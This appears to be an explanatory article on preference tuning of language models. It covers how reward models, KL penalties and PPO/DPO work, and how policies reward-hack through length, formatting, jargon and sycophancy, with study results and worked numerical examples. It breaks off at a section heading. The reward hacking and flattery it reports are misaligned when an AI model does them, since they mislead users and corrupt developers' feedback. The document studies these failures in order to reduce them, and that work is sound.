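# Reward hacking, distribution shift and stylistic over-optimisation in preference-tuned language models

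## How preference tuning works and where it can go wrong

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Preference tuning gives chat assistants much of their familiar style, including their warm tone, lists and headings. OpenAI established the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with InstructGPT in 2022 and used it again for ChatGPT.

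Preference tuning exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request. Instead, developers collect comparisons between answers, fit a score to them, and train the model to raise that score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the score as at best a proxy for what people want. Training can therefore raise the score without improving the model's answers.

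### From text predictor to pairs of answers

A pretrained model does little more than continue text. Lambert gave the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a fully tuned model of the same size, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

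Supervised fine-tuning is the first step in that conversion. Developers gather prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and continue next-word training on only those examples until the model answers questions instead of extending them. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million. Developers then usually keep two copies of the resulting model. One becomes the policy, which is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The other is frozen as the reference model, which developers use to measure how far the policy has moved.

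Comparisons show the model which of two passable answers is better and what to avoid, which examples of good answers don't. Developers sample two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater, who may be a contractor or another language model, picks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline. The other recommends saying that you were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The rater picks the polite draft. The dataset records the prompt, the two answers and the winner, but not the reason for the choice, so the same entry is evidence for preferring politeness, usefulness and length.

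### Turning choices into scores

The next step is to build a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number r, and adjust the whole until winning answers tend to score above losing ones. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices:

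P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A. A gap of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a gap of zero gives 50 per cent. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

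The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own. The formula also assumes that a single ranking lies behind the choices, but a group of raters may not have one. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three raters and three answers. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts even odds for every pair, although the raters split two to one each time.

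### Training the policy

Policy training then runs in a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts probability towards whatever scored well. With nothing to hold it back, this process would go wherever the score was highest, including places where the score is nonsense. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for distance:

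expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where x is the prompt and y the answer. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer, and it becomes large when the policy often produces answers that the reference model would almost never produce.

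This objective has an exact optimum:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β)

The policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. An answer that the reference model would never give stays at zero however well it scores. For any two answers, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one are multiplied by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With β = 10, a one-point gap multiplies the odds by 1.1, and the policy stays close to the reference model. With β = 1, the factor is 2.7. With β = 0.1, it is about 22,000, and the policy almost always gives the higher-scoring answer of the two unless the reference model strongly favoured the other.

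A one-point lead in reward corresponds to raters splitting 73 to 27. A policy trained with a small β turns that moderate majority into near certainty, and it amplifies moderate mistakes in the same way.

Developers cannot compute the optimum directly, because the rescaling covers every possible text, so they approach it through many small updates. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples answers from the current policy, uses a second network to estimate how much better than expected each token (a word or piece of a word) turned out, and limits how far one update can push that token's probability. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, with the margin measured in standard deviations.

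### Fixed data, fresh data and three shifts

PPO and GRPO are online methods, in which the policy keeps learning from answers it has just generated. Offline training uses answers collected beforehand, often from other models. The best-known offline method is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses the closed-form optimum above to train the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO is much simpler to run, and developers of leading models still use it widely, although Lambert interprets the published comparisons as showing that it performs slightly worse than online reinforcement learning.

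The comparisons used in preference tuning come from particular models, prompts and people at one point in time. A distribution shift occurs when later conditions differ from these, and it comes in three kinds.

Training changes what the policy writes, so it soon produces answers unlike any that the raters compared. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of answers that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. In offline training, the policy drifts in the same way, but nothing scores its new answers.

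A change in the prompts can cause a reward model to make errors even if the policy stays the same. For example, a reward model trained on short chat questions may later have to score long coding sessions, or medical questions in a language the raters did not speak.

The judgements can change too, so that the same two answers to the same prompt get a different verdict. Lambert points out that RLHF relies on the assumption that hired labellers' ratings in a controlled setting match what later users want. Standards also change over time. Some chat models in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, and developers have since narrowed the range of requests their models refuse. Labellers who preferred a cautious refusal under older guidelines could easily prefer the other answer now.

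### Reward hacking

Suppose someone asks whether eggs can be frozen in their shells. One answer is short and correct: "No, the shells can crack. Beat the eggs first and freeze them in a tub." Another praises the question, wrongly says yes, and gives an explanation, four numbered steps and a tip about labelling the carton, all under bold headings. A rater who knows nothing about eggs and has sixty more comparisons to do may well choose the second answer. If enough raters do the same on enough prompts, the reward model will score headings and confidence above accuracy.

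The formula for the optimum shows how an error in the reward model can make the policy worse even when optimisation works perfectly. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives the right one 90 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores the wrong one a single point higher. With β = 10, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer 11 per cent of the time, barely more than the reference model. This rises to 23 per cent with β = 1, and to more than 999 times in 1,000 with β = 0.1.

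Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward (the score that training maximises) in ways that damage the intended quality or leave it unchanged. Stylistic over-optimisation is reward hacking through surface features such as length, formatting, tone or stock phrases, as in the answer about eggs. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter formal definition, which counts optimising the proxy as hacking only if it lowers expected performance on the true objective. The looser definition suits style better, since much padding wastes the reader's time without making an answer false. The term "over-optimisation" on its own means training past the point where further gains in proxy reward lower true quality.

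Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high scores even on prompts it has never seen. Lambert attributes the problem to the score itself, which was never quite the right measure.

Wang and colleagues call the exploitation of surface features the most common form of reward hacking, and propose that compression explains why. On this account, a reward model has to reduce truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, and the traits that still affect that number are those that are easy to detect. They are also easy to produce, because adding a heading takes less effort than repairing an argument. The survey offers this as a hypothesis for organising the evidence, and it is plausible, but it doesn't predict which features a given reward model will overvalue.

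Preference tuning can also change a model's style without reward hacking. Lambert argues that tone and format affect how well people take in information, and a numbered list is often the better way to explain a procedure. Longer answers after tuning are a reason to look for reward hacking, but establishing it requires showing that the added length did not improve the answers.

### Why preference rewards remain in use

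An automatic check would have given the same score with or without the bold headings. For mathematics and code, developers now mostly train on such checks, in which a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns a score. One reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that popularised the approach, awarded 2 points for a correct answer, deducted 1.5 for a mismatch and 2 for a missing or unreadable answer, and added or subtracted 1 for format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, because a check gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lacks the exploitable flaws of a learned approximation.

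A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess backed by invented reasoning, as Wang and colleagues note. The larger limit is that programs cannot judge every kind of task. Lambert, for example, presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude and one by ChatGPT, and asks which is better; no program can settle that. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) makes the general point that an open-ended request can have many valid answers, each of which satisfies different parts of it. In one practical example, Zeng and colleagues report that a version of DeepSeek's model trained purely on rule-based rewards mixed languages in its output, and that the company used supervised and preference-based training in the final stages to improve its language.

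In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the reward from the effect of the prompts. They trained the same small base model, Qwen3-4B, several times with PPO on 5,000 prompts, changing only where the prompts came from and what scored the answers. They set β to zero, which removed the penalty for distance from the starting model. In the table, the two mathematics columns give the percentage of problems solved. The two chat columns give the percentage of open-ended prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a fixed rival's.

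| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, automatic check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training with a reward model on chat prompts, without reference solutions, nearly matched training with an automatic check on MATH500. It did worse on the harder AIME problems but far better on open-ended conversation. Using a reward model on mathematics prompts produced little of this conversational gain, so the gain needed both the learned reward and prompts that allow better and worse answers. A model trained with an automatic check on 46 times as many prompts did not close the gap, scoring only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

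These chat figures are somewhat suspect because the judge was also a language model and may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. The tuned model's answers grew longer as the training prompts became more open-ended. Yin and colleagues therefore also report Arena-Hard scores corrected for length and formatting, and the lead remained, at 77.0 against 62.8. Padding and markdown are thus poor explanations for the result, but the correction does not cover tone or flattery, which could still account for part of it.

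## What raters reward and what the reward model learns from them

Some of a reward model's biases towards surface features come from the raters, who vote for responses with those features. Others appear only in the reward model, which can learn a weak pattern from the votes and apply it where raters would not.

### Measuring the pull of style on votes

The correction for length and formatting in Yin and colleagues' chat scores follows a method that researchers developed for human votes. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, using one score β for each language model where a reward model has one score r for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that ran the site, added style to the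 formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z measures how much more of one surface feature answer A has than answer B, and the matching γ measures that feature's effect on the vote. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, then put the results on a common scale. As a result, 20 extra tokens produce a much larger z when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. A logistic regression then fits every β and γ together. If a model tends to win only when its answer is longer, the regression attributes those wins to length and lowers the model's score.

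Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. At that value, when two models are otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins about 56 per cent of votes. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be long. Adjusting for style moved Grok-2-mini from sixth place to eighteenth, GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth.

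Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, ran a larger version of this analysis on Compar:IA, an arena operated by the French government. They had 137,293 votes with a clear winner, covering 116 models after minor exclusions. They measured only the text on the screen when the person voted, and they added emoji, code blocks, readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety to the features. Their main measure of variety is the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on the answer's length.

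The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation lead in each feature raises the odds of winning. All the estimates control for which model wrote the answer. The last column uses the 127,092 votes that had every measurement.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
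| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Most of the formatting estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes some of the others' effects. The estimates for bold and vocabulary variety shrank least. The variety result also held with common function words or capitalised words excluded, though it may partly reflect technical vocabulary.

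Length looks much less important here than in Chatbot Arena, partly because the methods differ. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length to the formatting features alone, it had the largest coefficient. That coefficient shrank only when they included the language measures, some of which overlap with length. The two teams also scaled their features differently, so their coefficients aren't directly comparable.

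These effects are small for any single vote. An 11 per cent rise in the odds shifts an even contest to about 53 to 47, and adding length and language to the formatting model raised the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5 to 64.2 per cent. However, a policy in training can gain that small advantage on every answer it writes.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 1st with the site's own style adjustment and 47th without it. Expecting GPT-5.3 to do well is not an independent test of the adjusted list, though it will make that list more believable.

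Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks that involve no human votes. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven, though none of the decreases was statistically clear. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The team could not match GPT-5.3 to the index. The adjustment changes what the ranking measures, but there is no evidence that it brings the ranking closer to capability. The choice matters because developers tune models for these rankings, as Meta did with a version of Llama 4 that it entered on Chatbot Arena.

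### Agreement and flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied regression to features that take some judgement to detect. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. A regression on these labels correctly predicted the raters' choices 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. The effect of matching beliefs was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

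Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people prefer a truthful answer to one that agrees with the user. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access or other means of checking facts, then chose between an answer that explained the mistake and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. The endorsing answers were unusually strong because the team had picked each from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. They had no stake in the beliefs, so they made mistakes because they could not always tell which answer was right, not because they wanted to be agreed with.

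An answer should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, sorted the user's claims by whether they deserved agreement. A language model graded the claims and rated how far each answer validated the user. On a held-out set, its judgements of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched those of human experts 92.9 per cent of the time. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons won by the more validating answer minus the percentage won by the less validating one.

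| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors, on their own prompts | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if the request were theirs | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for validation is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets, which weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like flattery. The last column is more troubling because the three groups differ there. Visitors voting on answers to their own prompts strongly favoured validation of claims that the grader judged invalid, crowdworkers playing the part of the user favoured it slightly, and the Community Alignment annotators leaned against it.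 The comparison suggests that people judge worse when the claim is their own, but does not establish it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

Experiments that assign people to different assistants give firmer evidence. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three with 2,405 participants. Some participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received replies endorsing their behaviour rated the replies' quality 9 to 15 per cent higher than those who received disapproving ones. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it, even though the endorsement left them surer that they were right and less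 willing to repair the relationship.

That comparison has two poles and no middle. Cheng and colleagues omitted a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Their result could therefore mean that people love flattery, that they dislike criticism, or both. Three other studies included something in between:

- In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant won 54.6 per cent of the choices. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, and were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.
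- Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people use it to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. The version told to put accuracy first kept to the truth far better under pressure, scoring 81.9 per cent on a test where the ordinary version scored 59.6. Users found it less respectful and less satisfying. Two versions told to be more agreeable, however, earned no better ratings than the ordinary one.
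- Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people consult a chatbot on decisions such as how to invest or divide money. The ordinary chatbot already offered 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Participants found a version with extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

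Together, these results suggest that approval rises with agreeableness up to a point and then levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that existing models may already be near the peak. The forced choice among three assistants fits this pattern less well, since its sycophantic option still beat a neutral one, although a neutral assistant may be less warm than the ordinary chatbots in the other two experiments. Ordinary chatbots have also already been through preference tuning, so the same kinds of ratings may have helped put them near the peak.

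How much warmth sways a rater depends on which two answers the rater compares. Raters are likely to choose a warm endorsement over a blunt correction, but they may not choose a gushing answer over a moderately friendly one. Even so, training can make a model more flattering than users want, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

### A taste for familiar wording

Raters also seem to favour text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and connect it to psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to believe what is easy to read. To measure familiarity, they used the probability that a pretrained model assigns to a text, since a model trained to predict ordinary writing gives ordinary writing a high probability. They then wrote the reward as

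r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

The team tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with identical correctness ratings, more predictable answers still tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. The paired answers could still differ in ways other than correctness. A predictable answer may be easier to follow, for example, in which case part of α reflects a benefit to the reader.

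Whatever its cause, the preference has a precise effect on training. Put this reward into the formula for the optimal policy from the previous section, and the reference model's probability appears twice, once as the starting point and once inside the reward. The two combine into a power:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two jokes about coffee are equally good, and the reference model tells the more familiar one 60 per cent of the time when it tells either. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, γ is 2 and the familiar joke's share rises to 69 per cent. With β = 0.1, γ is 6 and the share is 92 per cent. This happens even though no rater said the familiar joke was funnier, because a slight preference for ordinary wording decides between equally good jokes and optimisation amplifies it.

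Zhang and colleagues suggest that this preference is one cause of mode collapse, the tendency of tuned models to give nearly the same joke or story every time. Because the preference is in the ratings, even a reward model that fitted them perfectly would reproduce it. Mode collapse is not inevitable, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the outputs of some models on some datasets vary too much.

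A preference for predictable text is compatible with the Compar:IA result, where varied vocabulary won votes, because an answer can use many different words that are each what a reader would expect in context.

### Whether style is a bias or part of the answer

Those who treat style as a bias argue that developers collect comparisons to learn which answer is more accurate, complete or useful, and that a model can easily add bold type to an answer that is none of these. On this view, a ranking or a reward model should exclude votes given for formatting, just as an examiner should ignore neat handwriting.

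Lambert and others take the opposing view that presentation affects how well an answer works. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals help people remember and apply what they read. Those studies concerned teaching materials, so they apply to chatbot answers only by analogy. The Compar:IA votes also offer some support. Code blocks were associated with winning on programming requests and losing on general writing tasks, and bold showed no benefit in translations, where it has no obvious use. These breakdowns relied on a rough keyword sorting of prompts, but they suggest that voters reward formatting where it is useful. The same may be true of length. A standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6 per cent among shorter answers but by only 6.3 per cent among longer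 ones. One would expect a smaller difference if voters were responding to length alone, so they may have preferred longer answers because the short ones were incomplete.

Votes alone cannot show whether voters reward bold type itself or the quality that happens to accompany it. In one hypothetical arena, voters ignore bold type, but the better answers happen to use more of it, so answers with more bold win 60 per cent of contests. In another, all the answers are equally good, but voters prefer bold type, so answers with more of it again win 60 per cent. The two arenas produce the same records, and a regression gives bold the same coefficient in both. Subtracting the effect of bold removes real information about quality in the first arena but removes an error in the second.

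Giving each language model its own score helps only partly. It accounts for the possibility that strong models use more bold in general, but a model may also use more bold on the prompts where its answers have more content. LMSYS made the same point about length, noting that answers that include their reasoning are longer and may also be correct more often.

An arena could test the effect of formatting on votes by randomly choosing whether each visitor sees an answer with or without it. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend this experiment. In their own data, a standard deviation of extra bold was associated with 15.8 per cent higher odds of winning in single-exchange conversations and 3.1 per cent higher odds in longer ones. They predict that, if people use formatting as a quick guide when they have little else to go on, randomly adding it will also matter more in short conversations.

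Even that experiment would show only that formatting changes votes, not whether voters were wrong to be influenced by it. To find that out, researchers have to measure how the answer affected readers, such as whether they understood it or made fewer mistakes afterwards. Naveed and Fain did something similar for flattery by grading the emails that participants finally sent. Satisfaction differed between assistants, but the quality of the emails did not differ detectably.

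### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can easily run the randomised experiment on a reward model, because the model will score any text they give it. This is called a counterfactual test, because it measures what the score would have been if one feature of the answer had been different.

1. Choose a prompt and an answer to it.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer to strengthen one feature, for example by turning prose into bullet points, and tell it to leave everything else alone.
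3. Have the language model rewrite the result to take the feature out again. The fair comparison is between the two rewrites, because any small improvement or damage that comes from rewriting then affects both.
4. Score both versions with the reward model and subtract.
5. Repeat over many prompts, and show the same pairs to people.

Suppose the prompt asks how to descale a kettle, and the reward model scores a plain answer at 2.1 and the same answer with bullet points at 2.9. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 per cent of raters would choose the bullet points. If 69 per cent do choose them, the prediction is correct, and any fault lies in the raters' preferences. If raters split evenly, the gap should be zero, and the model overvalues the bullet points by 0.8.

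The gap also shows how much better a plain answer's content must be to match the bulleted version's score. A different plain answer whose better advice added half a point would still score 0.3 lower than the bulleted version.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied this test to five features: length, list structure, technical jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad statements instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 prompts for each feature. They tested four open reward models, all trained on a collection of comparisons called Skywork, and three commercial models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people judged each pair, and the study took the majority verdict as the human choice.

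The reward models scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs. People disagreed with the models less on this feature than on any other, at about 15 per cent. This comes close to an experiment that the arenas have not run, and it indicates that people prefer lists even when the wording is much the same.

When an answer was merely stretched, the reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1 per cent of the time, but people chose it only 33.7 per cent of the time. Longer answers do win votes in arenas. The likeliest explanation is that longer answers ordinarily often have extra content, and that the reward models learned to credit the length itself.

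The same error is even clearer with jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs and found that when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. In the test pairs, where a rewrite had added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people chose the jargon version only 20.9 per cent of the time, but the reward models scored it higher in 47.5 per cent of pairs. Technical terms in an ordinary answer can indicate that the writer knows the subject, but the reward model still gives credit for them when they are added without that knowledge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen with agreement. When the training comparisons contain many correct claims, there is good reason to prefer answers that validate them, but a reward model may learn that validation is good in general.

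Structure had the largest imbalance in the training pairs. When one answer had a list and the other was plain prose, the one with the list won 65.5 per cent of the time. On average across all five features, the reward models favoured answers with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly favoured answers with less of it (−0.12) on the same test pairs.

How often the more agreeable answer was chosen depended on the judge. People chose it about half the time, reward models somewhat less often, and the commercial language models in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of cases. Developers who replace human raters with a language model to save money may therefore be adding flattery to their data. Reward models can also score agreement above accuracy. On the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues collected, the preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of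 the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher in 45 per cent of cases.

The test has three weaknesses. First, rewriting usually changes the content too. In one of the team's examples of added length, a sentence about exercise gains a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. Second, a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 0.8. Third, the human verdicts are noisy. The reported agreement rate implies that all three people agreed on only about one length pair in six, so a reward model could not have matched the majority much of the time. The overall disagreement of 39.4 per cent therefore includes a good deal of disagreement among people.

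Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterexamples to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and still labelled it the loser. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with a few hundred ordinary pairs. The table shows the change in percentage points.

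| Feature | How often the altered answer scores higher | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. It fell most for vagueness, but three of the researchers provided the human verdicts there because the questions needed expertise. The largest gain therefore depends on the judgement of people who knew what the study was about.

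For structure and sycophancy, the repair slightly reduced the reward models' agreement with people, though the changes could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so there was no excess to remove. The counterexamples probably contributed, because every one of them puts the feature in the rejected response. This teaches the reward model that lists make a response worse, when it was meant to learn that a list alone doesn't make a response better.

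The experiment also helps explain where the errors come from. A few hundred new pairs shifted the scores substantially, so the comparisons strongly influence what a reward model credits. A correlation between training pairs and scores would be weaker evidence, because it could have a hidden cause, such as preferences the underlying language model already had.

### What this means for collecting comparisons

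Raters need some way to check facts. The crowdworkers who endorsed persuasive falsehoods had none, and collecting more votes under the same conditions would mainly have measured the same mistakes more precisely. Developers can address the cause by giving raters search tools or reference answers, or by using raters who know the subject. Asking for correctness and overall preference separately, as HelpSteer does, also lets a developer see when the two differ.

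The time raters spend on each comparison probably matters too, although none of these studies varied it directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid for about four minutes per comparison and required a written reason, and their raters turned down padding and jargon. Bold type also had less influence in longer Compar:IA conversations, which is consistent with an effect of time. But people decided for themselves whether to continue, so the short conversations may include disproportionately many impatient visitors and easy questions. A developer could test this cheaply by giving the same pairs to two groups with different time limits and comparing how often each picks the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

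Users who compare responses in the middle of their own disputes are likely to favour the ones that validate them, so someone with no stake should judge at least some of the comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing on a broader group of annotators, then sorting the data by whether the user's claim is valid and rebalancing it before training. A single round won't be enough, because raters come to expect more as models improve.

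Developers can most directly control what a reward model learns about style by choosing which pairs of answers raters compare. If both answers have similar length and formatting, raters must choose between them on other grounds, and the reward model cannot learn from that choice that longer is better. However, matched pairs cannot teach the reward model how much style should count, and it may keep whatever stylistic biases it already had. Developers therefore also need pairs with the same content in different styles, such as a list and a paragraph, labelled by people who are free to prefer either. The labels should record whichever style raters prefer, or a tie if they see no difference in quality. Training on ties pushes the reward model towards scoring such answers equally.

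## How hard to optimise against a learned reward

Better comparisons reduce a reward model's errors but do not remove them, so developers also have to decide how hard to optimise the policy against the reward model's scores. Too little optimisation leaves mistakes in the policy that the reward model could have corrected, while too much leads the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Why quality rises and then falls

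Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a question. The reference model gives a plain wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a plain right answer 58 per cent and a polished wrong answer 2 per cent. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so it ranks the two plain answers correctly but overvalues polish. The formula for the optimal policy gives these results as the KL weight β falls:

| β | Plain, wrong | Plain, right | Polished, wrong | Mean proxy reward | KL from reference |
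|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 19% | 74% | 7% | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.67 | 12% | 76% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 74% | 19% | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 35% | 65% | 1.65 | 2.07 |

The share of correct answers peaks at 76 per cent and then falls well below its starting level, while the mean reward rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only the reward would miss the decline.

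As β falls, an answer's share grows while its reward is above the policy's current average and shrinks once its reward is below it. The average starts at 0.62, so at first the right answer gains share and the plain wrong one loses it. The polished wrong answer grows faster but starts with a tiny share. Once its growth has raised the average to 1, the right answer's reward, the right answer stops gaining, and further optimisation replaces right answers with polished wrong ones.

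An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed little of the problem. When one right and one wrong answer are drawn from the reference model, the wrong one is plain 95 per cent of the time, and the reward model ranks the pair correctly. When the pairs are drawn from the policy at β = 0.25, the wrong answer is nearly always polished, and the reward model ranks fewer than 1 per cent of pairs correctly.

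### The founding experiment

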